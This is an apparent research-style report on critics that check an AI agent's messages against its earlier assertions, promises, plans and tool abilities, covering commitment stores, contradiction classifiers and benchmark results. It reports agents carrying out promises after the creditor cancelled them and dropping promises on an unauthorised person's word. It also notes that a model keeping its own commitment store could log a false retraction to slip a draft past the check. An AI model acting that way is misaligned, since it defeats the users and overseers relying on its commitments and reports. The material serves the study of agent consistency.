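# Critics that check what an AI agent says against its earlier statements and promises

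## What a critic of an agent's messages does

A critic is a component of an AI system that judges a message drafted by another component. It can block the message, rank it against alternatives, send it back for rewriting or give it a score. The critics in this report look for messages that do not fit what the agent has already said, plans to do, can do or later does. An agent here is a program that uses a language model to talk to people or other programs and can also act by calling tools such as a calendar or a search engine. The notion of commitment behind these critics is older than language models. According to *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), theorists of software agents used it from about 1990, at first for an agent's persistence in its own intentions and later for a relation in which one agent owes another an action.

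Suppose a scheduling assistant can only read calendars and edit invitations, and runs only when its user writes to it. Dana asks it to schedule an hour-long meeting with her colleague Tom. "Tom is free all Thursday afternoon," it replies. Dana suggests Thursday at three. "Tom has another meeting until four on Thursday," the assistant answers, "so I've invited him for Friday at ten. I'll message you the moment he accepts. Once you tell me the room, I'll add it to the invitation." Later, Dana writes that she has Room 12. The assistant replies, "Room 12 is a good choice," but it doesn't add the room to the invitation.

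The remark about Tom's other meeting contradicts the assistant's previous message, and a critic needs only the transcript of earlier statements to see this. The assistant can't keep its offer to message Dana when Tom accepts, because it does not run until Dana writes again and so will not notice the acceptance by itself. The transcript doesn't show this, so the critic also needs a description of the agent's abilities, meaning its tools and when it runs. The assistant could have kept its promise about the room, because it had the right tool and Dana's message had set it running. It broke that promise only when the turn ended with the invitation unchanged, so the critic needs the log of later actions to detect the failure.

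A critic can also compare a message with the agent's current plan. Suppose the assistant keeps a list of the steps it is going to take, and the list didn't include adding a room when the assistant offered to add one. A critic with access to the list could have objected then, an hour before Dana sent the room number. The designers of an AI agent can sometimes read its plan, which is rarely possible with a human speaker. If the list did include the step and the assistant skipped it anyway, this comparison would have missed the problem. The agent's later actions show whether it kept its promise, but they haven't happened yet when a critic checks a message before it is sent, so the critic has to rely on the plan.

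### Assertions and promises

In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, the philosopher John Searle classifies speech acts (the things people do in uttering sentences) mainly by their point. The point of an assertion, such as "Tom is free", is to commit the speaker to the truth of the claim, and the speaker expresses a belief by making it. The point of a promise, such as "I'll add the room", is to commit the speaker to a future course of action, and the speaker expresses an intention.

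Searle adds a difference in what he calls direction of fit, and illustrates it with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes, so that they end up with identical lists. If the detective finds that he wrote "bacon" when the man bought pork chops, he can correct the word. If the shopper bought pork chops by mistake, editing his list doesn't fix the error. Assertions are like the detective's list, in that the words have to match the world, and promises are like the shopper's. The assistant can correct a false remark about Tom's Thursday with another sentence, but to fix the missing room it has to edit the invitation.

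A critic compares propositions, which are claims apart from their wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* entry gives the example of "The door is shut", "Is the door shut?" and "Shut the door!", which use the same proposition, that the door is shut, to make a statement, ask a question and give an order. The entry also notes that wording often doesn't show which act the speaker is performing. "You'll be more punctual in the future" may be a prediction, a command or a threat. Similarly, "The room will be on the invitation" could be a forecast or a promise, and a critic has to decide which before it knows what to compare the sentence with.

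A speaker can withdraw an assertion alone but needs the recipient's permission to withdraw a promise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. If the assistant had written "I misread Tom's calendar, he is busy until four", it would have retracted its earlier statement, and Dana would have had no contradiction to complain of. Because speakers can withdraw what they said, a critic needs a commitment store, which is a running record of what each speaker currently stands by. Rules or a language model update this record after every message.

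Searle's analysis of promising allows a critic to fault a promise before it is due. In the chapter *The structure of illocutionary acts* (1969), he looks for the conditions of a promise that is both successful and non-defective, and observes that a promise with some defects is still a promise. Sacramento State's course summary, *What is a Speech Act by John Searle*, lists his rules: the speaker must speak of a future act of their own, the hearer must want it, it must not be obvious that the speaker would do it anyway, the speaker must intend to do it, and the utterance counts as taking on an obligation. Someone who promises lunch with no intention of turning up breaks the rule about intention but has still promised. A critic that reads the agent's plan is in effect testing this rule, using the plan in place of a state of mind that a program may or may not have.

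That list leaves out ability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one can promise only what lies in the future and under one's control, or at least not something that both parties plainly see to be impossible. Dana does not plainly see that the assistant can't do what it said, since nobody has told her when it runs. From her side it made a promise, though one that was defective from the start. Tang and colleagues call this an empty commitment. A critic can catch it as soon as the agent speaks, because the agent's configuration already determines whether it can keep the promise.

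### The critic as a function, and its uses

A critic can be written as a function f(m, r, k), where m is the proposed message, r is the record of earlier messages and commitments, and k is the context, including the plan, the tools, the time and any other facts available to the system. The function may return a yes or no, a number, or a verdict with a reason. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026), a benchmark for consistency in interactive stories, includes a similar checker. A language model receives the story's commitments, the current facts and the interaction history, then judges whether each commitment is satisfied or pending and gives a reason that cites particular facts. It must answer "pending" when the evidence is ambiguous. This checker audits commitments already in force and does not take m as an input. Adding m would make it a critic.

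If the critic objects to a draft such as "I'll message you the moment he accepts", the system can block it and resample, which means drawing another draft from the language model. The model picks its words partly at random, so the new draft may not repeat the promise. If the model makes the same mistake every time, resampling only adds delay. Designers have to cap the number of attempts and decide whether the system then sends nothing, a stock sentence, or the least bad draft.

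In reranking, the critic scores several drafts and the system sends the one with the highest score, perhaps after adding a separate score for relevance or style. The critic only has to rank the drafts correctly, but the system always sends one, even when all of them are bad.

In rewriting, the system keeps the draft and returns it to a language model with instructions about the fault. A guard is a critic that checks each finished reply before the user sees it and sends faulty ones back for rewriting. Tang and colleagues built a guard that sent back 29.2 per cent of the replies it checked. Their guard does not change the agent's tool calls. In Dana's case, it could replace the empty promise with "Ask me later whether he has accepted", which is honest and useful, but it could not add a room to an invitation.

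The last use is in training, after conversations have ended. Developers train the agent on the critic's scores so that it produces more of the messages the critic rates well. Because the log is complete, the critic can also check each message against what the agent did later. This training also rewards messages whose faults the critic misses.

A general judge of quality or harm can't replace this critic, because it checks only whether a reply is fluent, relevant, polite and harmless. "Tom has another meeting until four on Thursday" passes on every count. Giving such a judge the whole transcript helps only if it compares the reply with earlier turns. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates test conversations for judges of multi-turn dialogue, includes a flaw designed around this difficulty. The simulated assistant contradicts one of its own correct earlier turns by changing a qualifier, so that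 a "primary factor" becomes "one of several factors". Each turn reads well enough alone, so a judge can find the fault only by comparing the two.

Some evidence suggests that judging debaters on persuasiveness and judging them on their commitments give different results in practice. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) ran 192 debates among 13 students and nine variants of language models. Their platform tracks each debater's commitments and declares a winner when someone concedes the opponent's original claim or retracts their own. Crowdworkers who compared excerpts from the debates for persuasiveness ranked all nine model variants above every human. Under the platform's formal adjudication, the models did substantially worse and humans were competitive. The gap was wider for variants that split the work among several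 components, including a reranker that picked the most persuasive candidate sentence.

The comparison is only suggestive. The crowdworkers saw just four consecutive turns at a time and agreed poorly with each other, and the formal loser of a debate may not have contradicted anything. The models (GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium) are also old now.

### Recall, precision and flag rate

Critics wrongly flag some messages and wrongly pass others. The table lists ten messages that the scheduling assistant might propose on different occasions, with an imaginary critic's verdict on each.

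| Proposed message | Relevant record or ability | Truly bad? | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tom is busy on Thursday until four." | Earlier: "Tom is free all Thursday afternoon." | yes | yes |
| "I'll message you when Tom accepts." | Runs only when the user writes | yes | yes |
| "I'll phone the restaurant at noon." | Has no telephone | yes | yes |
| "The meeting takes up most of the morning." | Earlier: "The meeting lasts half an hour." | yes | no |
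| "I was wrong, Tom is free on Friday." | Earlier: "Tom is busy on Friday." | no | yes |
| "Ask me on Monday and I'll check for replies." | Runs when the user writes | no | yes |
| "Friday at ten suits you both." | Both calendars are open | no | no |
| "I can't send reminders, but your phone can." | Has no reminder tool | no | no |
| "Room 12 holds eight people." | Nothing earlier about the room | no | no |
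| "Which day do you prefer?" | A question, which asserts nothing | no | no |

Recall is the share of bad messages that the critic flags. Of the ten messages, four are bad and the critic flags three of them, so recall is 3/4. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are bad. It is 3/5 here because the critic mistook an open retraction for a contradiction and a feasible promise for an empty one. The flag rate is the share of all messages that the critic flags, here 5/10, and measuring it takes no human labour. To measure precision, someone has to read the flagged messages, and recall requires reading the unflagged ones as well, which takes the most work.

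These figures determine what blocking can achieve. Let p be the share of bad drafts, r the recall and f the share of good drafts that the critic flags by mistake. If the system resamples until a draft passes, and every new draft is as likely to be bad as the last, the share of bad messages among those it sends is

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

With the numbers from the table (p = 0.4, r = 0.75, f = 1/3), this comes to 0.2. The critic halves the share of bad messages, but the agent has to write two drafts on average for each message it sends.

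Precision depends heavily on how common the fault is. If only 40 of 1,000 messages are bad, the same critic still catches 30 of them, but it also flags 320 of the 960 good ones, and its precision falls from 60 per cent to under 9. Tang and colleagues report a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.69 for their checker against human labels, but half of the labelled replies came from those in which the checker had already found a promise or a false claim of finished action. Precision could well be lower in traffic where users seldom ask for something to be done later.

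### Consistency is not truth

Dana's conversation doesn't show which statement about Tom's Thursday is true. If Tom does have a meeting until four, the assistant's first message was wrong and its second was correct, but a critic that checks for contradictions would block the second. Resampling would then push the assistant back towards saying that Tom is "free all Thursday afternoon", which is consistent with its first message but false.

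If two statements about the same state of affairs contradict each other, at least one is false. But if Tom accepted another meeting between the assistant's two messages, both may have been correct when sent. The absence of contradictions is much weaker evidence about truth, since an agent that is consistently wrong produces none. Comparing messages with the agent's plan has a similar limit, because a message can match a plan that rests on a misread calendar. Lists of tools and logs of actions are more reliable, because they record facts about the agent rather than more of its statements.

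Language models do get stuck in this way. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), in its review of earlier experiments, describes models that settle on a wrong reading of a vague request and struggle to recover, and suggests that they may rely too much on their own earlier mistakes. Holding such a model more firmly to its earlier statements could make the problem worse. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) examined how models respond to a user's attempts to correct them in four-turn conversations. Some almost completely resisted appropriate corrections, while others easily accepted inappropriate ones. A test of consistency alone would favour the models that resisted. A critic can avoid adding to this resistance by allowing open retractions and flagging only silent reversals, but it has to check Tom's calendar to tell whether a given retraction is warranted.

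## Commitment stores kept by rules and by language models

The commitment store comes from the philosophy of argument. C. L. Hamblin's *Fallacies* (1970) set out dialogue games, in which players take turns making moves under rules meant to keep out fallacious arguments. Each player has a public store of the propositions they have put forward or accepted, which need not match their private beliefs. In *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations*, Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra (2025) give the general requirement that each participant's commitments must be consistent with one another at any point in such a game.

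Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe's *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995) sorted dialogues into six types by how they start and what the participants want from them. A persuasion dialogue starts from a conflict of opinion, an inquiry from a lack of proof, and a deliberation from a need to act. The type matters to a critic because it changes what a retraction means. A debater loses by withdrawing their opening claim, but a doctor conducting an inquiry should drop a diagnosis when a test rules it out.

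A commitment store for arguments can be a list of propositions, but a promise also involves someone who must carry it out and someone who is entitled to complain if it is broken. *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) presents a theory of such social commitments for software agents, defines operations on them, and distinguishes explicit commitments from implicit ones. According to *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017), an independent observer who can read the messages can verify whether an agent kept a promise, but would have to know the agent's inner workings to verify its intentions.

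### The parts of a commitment and its life cycle

Tang and colleagues write a commitment as a tuple of six parts,

c = ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩.

The debtor x owes the creditor y the action α once the condition φ holds, within the time window δ, unless a release ρ ends the debt. When the scheduling assistant tells Dana, "Once you tell me the room, I'll add it to the invitation," the assistant is the debtor, Dana is the creditor, the condition is that Dana names a room, and the action is adding it to the invitation. Dana could release the assistant by saying the meeting has moved online. The promise gives no time window, so whatever maintains the commitment store has to supply one. The start of the meeting is an obvious limit, though Dana probably expects the assistant to add the room immediately.

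A commitment also has a life cycle. *Service-Oriented Computing* (Singh, 2019), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a buyer who commits to pay a seller for goods. At first the commitment is active and conditional. Delivery detaches it, so the buyer now owes the money outright. Payment satisfies it, even if the buyer pays before the goods arrive. If the goods arrive and the buyer never pays, the commitment is violated. If neither delivery nor payment happens, it expires and nobody is at fault.

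A program that has to give a verdict now can't easily judge that a commitment will never be met. The specification language Cupid, which *Tosca* (2017) uses, solves this with deadlines. In one example, a merchant's quote creates a commitment to ship. The customer has ten units of time after the quote to pay, and the merchant has five units after the payment to ship. Suppose the merchant quotes at time 0 and the customer pays at time 8. The merchant then has until time 13, and shipping at 14 is a violation. If the customer hasn't paid by time 10, the commitment expires.

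### Six moves through a store

For assertions the bookkeeping is simpler. Robinson and colleagues, whose debates between students and language models pitted persuasiveness against formal adjudication, took their update rules from a 2006 model of persuasion dialogue by Henry Prakken. Four kinds of move change a store:

- **claim φ** adds φ to the speaker's store, unless it is already there.
- **φ since S** adds the supporting propositions S.
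- **concede φ** adds φ, which the other speaker put forward, to the store of the person conceding.
- **retract φ** removes φ from the store of the speaker, who must have been committed to it.

Challenges ("why φ?") and neutral questions change neither store. In the dialogue below, p means that Thursday is the best day for the meeting, q means that Tom is free all Thursday afternoon, and r means that Tom has another meeting until four that day.

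| Move | Sentence | Type | Assistant's store | Dana's store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assistant: "Thursday is the best day for the meeting." | claim p | p | empty |
| 2 | Dana: "Why Thursday?" | why p | p | empty |
| 3 | Assistant: "Because Tom is free all Thursday afternoon." | p since q | p, q | empty |
| 4 | Dana: "All right, he's free that afternoon." | concede q | p, q | q |
| 5 | Assistant: "Tom has another meeting until four on Thursday." | claim r | p, q, r | q |
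| 6 | Assistant: "I take back what I said about his afternoon." | retract q | p, r | q |

The contradiction becomes detectable at move 5, when the assistant's store contains both q and r. A critic can find it before Dana reads the message by adding the drafted sentence to a copy of the store and checking the copy for consistency. But if the assistant puts moves 5 and 6 in one message, the store is consistent again by the end, and the message is an honest correction. The critic should therefore test after the whole message, because testing after every sentence would wrongly flag the correction.

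The rules don't specify that r contradicts q, and to a program these are just two letters. A classifier that compares pairs of sentences, or a language model, has to recognise that a man with a meeting until four isn't free all afternoon.

After move 6, Dana's store still contains q, which she accepted on the assistant's word. Her q and the assistant's r are a disagreement between two speakers, and a critic that pooled the stores would mistake it for a contradiction. Separate stores also show that Dana may still believe something the assistant has withdrawn. The assistant's own store still contains p, although the assistant has withdrawn the only reason it gave for p. Removing a premise doesn't remove the conclusion under these rules, so Dana would have to ask "why Thursday?" again to reveal that p has lost its support.

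### Language models as record keepers

In the table, someone has already labelled each sentence and reduced it to a proposition, but in free conversation a program has to do both. Robinson and colleagues used a chain of separate language model calls for this. The first call is a classifier that reads the two preceding turns and assigns each sentence exactly one type of move. This is a simplification, since "I misread his calendar, he's busy until four" both withdraws a proposition and asserts another.

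The system's next calls depend on the utterance's type. Before adding a claim or a supporting premise, the system asks a model whether the utterance is "already in or semantically similar to" the speaker's commitments, and discards the new sentence if it is. For a concession, one call checks whether the speaker has agreed to any of the opponent's commitments, and another checks whether they have agreed to the opponent's initial claim, which would end the debate. For a retraction, one call checks whether the speaker has withdrawn their own initial claim, which would also end the debate. Another checks whether they have withdrawn any commitment, and a follow-up call returns the sentences to delete.

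The platform that Robinson and colleagues describe puts both commitment stores in each language-model debater's prompt and tells the debater to be coherent with its commitments, but it relies on the debater to comply. None of the calls they describe checks whether a new proposition contradicts an old one, so a critic would have to add that check.

Robinson and colleagues reported accuracy only for the classifier, not for the redundancy, concession and retraction checks. They labelled 60 utterances by hand and had three models classify each one 20 times. The models' macro-F1 was between 0.60 and 0.62. (F1 combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1, and macro-F1 averages it over the types of move.) Much of the confusion was between "why" and "question", neither of which changes a store. On the four types that do change it, GPT-4o, the best of the three models, still scored only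 about 0.75. Some of the remaining errors are probably harmless, because mistaking a "since" for a "claim" adds a proposition either way, but a missed retraction leaves a withdrawn proposition in the store.

Errors early in the chain affect every later step. In the move 5 example, the sentences "Tom is free all Thursday afternoon" and "Tom has another meeting until four on Thursday" have the same subject and similar vocabulary, and a model could well classify them as similar. It would then discard r as a duplicate of the proposition it contradicts, and no later check could find the conflict. If instead the system misses the retraction at move 6, q stays in the store, and a critic will object whenever the assistant truthfully mentions Tom's meeting. The error also affects the drafts, because the debater reads the stores before it writes. Even a fairly accurate system will probably make an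 error in a long conversation. If each update is right 95 per cent of the time and errors are independent, the chance that twenty updates in a row are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent.

The debating language models also had a conflict of interest, because each decided for itself whether it had conceded or retracted. Robinson and colleagues chose this because human debaters also judge for themselves when they are beaten, but they warn that some models may concede more readily than others, and suggest comparing the outcomes with those of a neutral adjudicator. The case for separating the two roles is stronger for a critic, since a model that keeps its own store can get a draft past the check by recording a retraction it never stated in the conversation.

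### What wrong entries do later

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) directly tests how the contents of a store affect an agent's later actions. In a scripted company chat, an assistant promises a team member that it will do something when a condition holds, such as book a room once the agenda is final. Later someone cancels the request. After more chat, an automatic notice announces that the agenda is final, and the experimenters check whether the assistant books the room.

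Wei and colleagues varied who cancels the promise. Only the creditor, someone the creditor has named, or someone authorised by the operator's policy has what they call standing to release the assistant from it. A manager doesn't gain standing by rank alone. The assistant can therefore fail by dropping a promise because a bystander told it to, or by carrying it out after someone with standing has cancelled it. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, still acted in 69 per cent of runs after the creditor cancelled directly. In a typical transcript, it politely acknowledged the cancellation, then booked the room a few turns later.

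Some models did worse when shown a store that described the open promise correctly but didn't record releases. Each entry named the creditor and any delegate, but the store still listed the promise as open after the creditor had cancelled it. Gemma-4-12B acted on this outdated entry and carried out cancelled promises in 74 per cent of runs, compared with 53 per cent without the store. When the store also recorded releases, the figure fell to 32 per cent.

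In a further test, the models kept a ledger themselves. They could add entries and change an entry's status, and they saw the ledger again after every message. With the ledger, Gemma carried out promises it had been released from in only 4 per cent of runs. But it also entered a release in 84 per cent of the runs in which someone without the standing to grant one had spoken, and it acted on those mistaken entries too. Excluding promises it would have forgotten anyway, the rate at which it dropped promises on such a person's word rose from 11 to 55 per cent.

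One paragraph of policy on who may release a promise cut Gemma's false entries to 14 per cent. The commercial model gpt-6-luna behaved correctly in 49 per cent of runs with the policy alone and in 83 per cent with both the policy and the ledger. The other four models that kept ledgers gained 4 to 10 percentage points over the policy alone, with overlapping confidence intervals. The chats were synthetic and most runs used a single sample, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real offices. Wei and colleagues recommend that an entry include the promise's current status and the person who changed it, and this advice is still sound.

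### Agents that write their own entries

A designer can avoid having to extract commitments by having agents submit them in a form that a program can read directly. Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *GenCoord* with pairs of agents in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft objects. Each agent knows something its partner doesn't. For example, one may see an order for a crafting table while the other knows which of them should craft it.

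A message in GenCoord is a proposed division of work, in a compact notation. It lists the steps that the sender will take and the steps that it asks of its partner. If the two agents' proposals agree on what changes hands, and no step has to wait for itself, a program merges them into a commitment with two obligations. In Singh's notation, C(debtor, creditor, condition, outcome), these are

C(A, B, ⊤, H) and C(B, A, H, T).

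The symbol ⊤ means a condition that always holds, so A owes B the handover H unconditionally. B owes A the finished result T only after B receives the materials. The system checks the agents' inventories and the contents of chests to see whether H and T took place, so nobody has to interpret a sentence such as "I've brought the planks". It records receipt as an event, so the evidence remains after B uses up the planks.

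Zhu and colleagues compared the compact notation with the same fields written out in JSON, a common data format, and with free-form dialogue followed by extraction. Small models trained for each format completed all 128 test tasks in all three. The median time to reach a commitment was 2.3 seconds with the compact notation and 7.1 with both JSON and dialogue, so the time saved came from brevity, not structure. With a larger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the compact notation succeeded in 768 of 768 trials and dialogue in 766. Extraction was evidently not much of an obstacle here, but each task type offered two possible assignments and a shared list of skills, which leaves far less to misread than a political debate does.

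Structured entries can still be wrong. In runs where the agents had to choose an assignment from a written description, 2,198 trials failed after the agents had formed a commitment. In 2,181 of these, the agents did exactly what they had committed to do, but they had committed to the wrong division of work. A critic that compared their actions with the store would have passed nearly all of these failures. Writing a complete entry is also harder than filling in a familiar one. On a wider range of task structures, without further training, the small model produced the complete entry 43.1 per cent of the time.

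The method suits agents that talk to other agents. Dana wants sentences, so her assistant would have to write a sentence for her and an entry for the store, and the two could differ. The same mismatch was possible in the DeepSeek dialogues, because the controlling program looked for explicit markers of proposal and acceptance and ignored the prose around them. A critic would have to compare the sentence with the entry, which brings back part of the extraction problem, though an easier part because the entry specifies which proposition to look for.

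### Commitments fixed before the conversation

The story benchmark *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* uses commitments that its designers fixed in advance instead of extracting them from the conversation. Each of its 100 stories, which come from film synopses, has a list of these commitments. An invariant must stay true during some part of the story, such as that the player remains undercover until exposed. An ordering commitment requires one event to precede another, and an achievement is a goal that the player must reach. Every commitment has one condition for satisfaction and another for violation, so the model that marks commitments as pending or satisfied doesn't have to work out what anyone promised.

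Facts still have to be extracted from the narrator's replies. After each reply, an auditing model lists the facts that the reply adds or cancels and checks the reply against the commitments and a ledger of current facts. Because such auditors sometimes raise false alarms, another check has to confirm any conflict. The system writes the new facts into the ledger only if there is no confirmed conflict. It marks outdated facts as negated and keeps them for the record, but leaves them out of later checks. For example, after someone unlocks a door, the system no longer checks replies against "the door is locked". A critic could usefully follow the same order, checking a draft before recording its facts, since a rejected draft should not change the store.

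The narrators did badly against a simulated player who tried to break the story. The best, GPT-5.2, completed 20 turns without a conflict in 42 per cent of stories. Depending on the model, 40 to 68 per cent of runs contained a conflict with an established fact, and 24 to 54 per cent contained one with a commitment. Newer models may do better. The runs also provide little evidence on whether a store makes an agent more consistent, because the auditor ended a run at the first confirmed conflict instead of asking the narrator for another draft.

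HiAgent, a memory system that summarises the history for the model as it goes, reduced GPT-4o-mini's commitment conflicts from 26 to 4 per 100 runs. Fact conflicts fell only from 60 to 59, and cases where the narrator ignored the player's action rose from 13 to 38. The benchmark's designers suspect that the summaries lost the detail of what players did. If so, a record can help an agent keep to its obligations while making it more likely to ignore the latest message.

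The auditor seems fairly precise. Human experts reviewed 100 results for GPT-4o-mini and disputed only four, all borderline cases in which something in the story, or what a character knew, had changed. But the review did not measure how many conflicts the auditor missed. When three models audited GPT-4o-mini, they found commitment conflicts in 26, 32 and 41 per cent of runs, so the measured rate depends considerably on the choice of auditor.

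### What speakers leave unsaid

All these stores contain only what someone stated or a designer wrote down, but people convey more than that. When the assistant tells Dana, "I've invited him for Friday at ten," she will gather that Tom is free then, although the assistant never says so. People can also retract claims indirectly. In a discussion invented by Shaheen and colleagues, one medical expert diagnoses depression and another argues for hypothyroidism. The first expert replies, "You might be right," and recommends thyroid tests, which Shaheen and colleagues interpret as accepting the second expert's explanation. But the first expert never explicitly withdraws the diagnosis of depression, so the update rules would keep it in the store.

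Every commitment store is incomplete, but a critic can still use one to catch explicit conflicts. If two current entries contradict each other, no further entry can make them compatible. For example, if the store contains "Tom is free all Thursday afternoon", the critic can catch "Tom has another meeting until four on Thursday", whatever else the assistant has implied about Tom. Missing assertions lower the critic's recall but not its precision.

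This defence doesn't cover missing retractions and releases. A store that lacks them keeps entries that are no longer in force, and those entries cause false alarms. The expert who came round to hypothyroidism would trigger one by saying so plainly. Gemma took a wrong action for the same reason when using the store that omitted releases. A designer with limited effort should therefore work on detecting withdrawals before trying to capture more of what speakers imply. How much recall a partial store loses is unknown, since none of these studies counted the conflicts missed because a proposition was only implied.

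Adding implied propositions to the store would recover some of that recall but also cause false alarms. For example, "I've invited some of the team" suggests that the assistant left others out, but it could add "in fact, I've invited all of them" without contradicting itself. A critic that treated the suggestion as an assertion would wrongly flag the second message. Using Singh's distinction between explicit and implicit commitments, the store can label implied entries so that the critic blocks a draft that conflicts with a stated entry but has the agent ask a question when the draft conflicts with an implied one.

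At least one model already behaves somewhat like this. In the office chats of Wei and colleagues, gpt-6.1-sol had no policy to guide it and usually dropped a promise when a colleague with no authority to cancel it told the model to. When the colleague only hinted, with a remark such as "looks like we won't need a room after all", the model checked with the person it had made the promise to in 92 per cent of runs.

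## Classifiers that compare pairs of utterances

A critic that uses a commitment store still has to detect that "Tom is free all Thursday afternoon" conflicts with "Tom has another meeting until four on Thursday". The first learned critics treated this as natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding how a premise relates to a hypothesis. As a premise, the sentence about Tom's meeting entails "Tom has a meeting on Thursday", contradicts "Tom is free all Thursday afternoon", and is neutral towards "Room 12 holds eight people". Researchers already had large collections of labelled pairs for training NLI classifiers, but the sentences came from sources such as image captions rather than conversations.

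### Labels from persona facts

Welleck, Weston and colleagues made such a collection in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (2018), using Persona-Chat, a set of conversations in which crowdworkers play invented characters. Each character has a persona made up of a few sentences, such as "I have a pet dog". Annotators reduced each of the 10,832 persona sentences to a triple of subject, relation and object, in this case (i, have_pet, dog). A program then gave the same triple to an utterance if the sentence was in the speaker's persona and the utterance either contained the triple's object or closely resembled the sentence.

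The labels for pairs followed from the triples by rule. Two sentences with the same triple entail each other. Contradictions came from changing one part of a triple:

- **The relation.** "Like" becomes "dislike", which pairs a speaker who enjoys cooking with one who doesn't.
- **The object.** "Short" becomes "tall", or one profession replaces another.
- **A number.** Three sisters become four.

Neutral pairs came from small talk, from different facts about the same character, and from relations that Welleck and colleagues assumed to be independent, such as owning a car and having pets. The training set contained 310,110 pairs.

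Welleck and colleagues count two utterances as contradictory if the same character would be unlikely to say both, so "i'm a lawyer" conflicts with "i'm a doctor", although some people are both. This broad definition is reasonable for small talk, but it could lower precision when checking a working assistant, because "The meeting is about the budget" and "The meeting is about hiring" can both be true of one meeting.

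The rules also made mistakes. Three people labelled each of the 16,500 test pairs, and Welleck and colleagues discarded the quarter on which fewer than two agreed with the rule, leaving 12,376. Nobody checked the training pairs this way. On the remaining test pairs, the better of their two classifiers, ESIM, was right 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for a classifier trained on image captions. When ESIM received the triples instead of the sentences, its accuracy rose to 99.7 per cent, so most of the difficulty was in working out what proposition each sentence expressed.

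A language model might learn to keep track of its speaker's commitments without a critic. Beyer, Loáiciga and Schlangen (2021), in *Is Incoherence Surprising?*, tested this with the 4,041 contradictory pairs that had passed the human check. They measured surprisal, which for a word t is −log₂ p(t), where p(t) is the probability the model gives t after the preceding text. They averaged it over the second sentence of each pair, once with a change-of-speaker marker between the sentences and once without. If the model tracks commitments, "I am a kindergarten teacher" should have a higher surprisal after "i am a nurse" when the same person says both than when different people do.

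DialoGPT, a dialogue model trained on Reddit, matched this prediction for 59 per cent of the pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The test has no compatible pairs for comparison, so the marker itself may account for some of the difference. Beyer and colleagues also found doubtful items among the supposed contradictions. In one, a kindergarten teacher says that her nursing skills help when she volunteers.

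### A penalty for contradiction

Welleck and colleagues used their classifier to rerank the replies of a chatbot that chooses from a list of existing utterances. Let sᵢ be the chatbot's score for candidate i, with the candidates in order, so that s₁ is the highest score. The classifier compares each candidate with every sentence in the chatbot's persona. The contradiction score cᵢ is 0 if it finds no contradiction, and otherwise the highest confidence with which it predicts one. The new score is

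sᵢ′ = sᵢ − λ(s₁ − sₖ)cᵢ.

The constants λ and k set the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, if the classifier is certain that the top candidate is contradictory, that candidate's score drops to the score of the candidate in position k. Suppose three candidates have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and k = 3. If the classifier is 75 per cent confident that the first contradicts the persona, and finds no contradiction in the other two, the first candidate's new score is 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.6, and the chatbot sends the second. If every candidate has the same contradiction score, the penalty doesn't change their order.

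The critic compares candidates only with the persona, which works like a commitment store written before the conversation. Welleck and colleagues left comparison with the chatbot's earlier utterances to future work.

In an automatic test, the chatbot chose from 31 candidates, ten of which contradicted a fact in its persona. With λ = 1 and k = 10, reranking cut the share of contradictory choices from 32.5 to 9.0 per cent for facts about what the character has, from 17.6 to 4.1 per cent for likes, and from 8.0 to 5.7 per cent for attributes. The test used the triples, rather than the classifier's output, to determine which choices were contradictory. But the same kind of rule had produced the classifier's training labels, so an error in the rules would have affected both the training and the test.

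Annotators also held 100 conversations with each version of the chatbot and marked the utterances that contradicted its persona or something it had said earlier. They marked 23 per cent of utterances without reranking and 19 per cent with it. After a statistical adjustment for differences between annotators and for the chatbot getting worse in later turns, the estimates were 25 and 16 per cent, with standard deviations of 8 and 6 points. Reranking probably helped, but the reduction could be about a sixth, as in the raw figures, or more than a third, as in the adjusted ones. The critic could not have caught some of the marked contradictions, because it was not given the earlier utterances.

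### One earlier utterance at a time

Persona facts cover only a small part of what people can contradict. *I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) introduced DECODE, a dataset of contradictions on any subject. Nie and colleagues showed crowdworkers part of an existing conversation and asked them to continue it so that the last utterance contradicted something earlier, and to mark the utterances it contradicted. The workers wrote 17,713 such conversations, and Nie and colleagues added an equal number without a contradiction. The development and test sets include only contradictions that three other people confirmed.

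Nie and colleagues then compared two ways of using the same pretrained language model, RoBERTa, to detect contradictions. The whole-dialogue method joins all the earlier utterances into one text, with markers for the speakers, and classifies the last utterance against it. The structured method pairs the last utterance uₙ with each earlier utterance by the same speaker, and takes the highest score:

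ŷ = max { f(uᵢ, uₙ) : uᵢ ∈ S }.

S is the set of that speaker's earlier utterances, and f is the classifier's probability that a pair is contradictory. The method flags the last utterance if ŷ exceeds 0.5, so one suspicious pair is enough. It also identifies the pair, which a system could pass to the agent with a request to rewrite the utterance.

| Accuracy (per cent) | Structured | Whole dialogue |
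|---|---|---|
| Conversations that people wrote | 93.2 | 96.9 |
| Conversations between people and chatbots | 84.7 | 70.0 |
| Written conversations without the contradicted turns | 78.4 | 34.4 |

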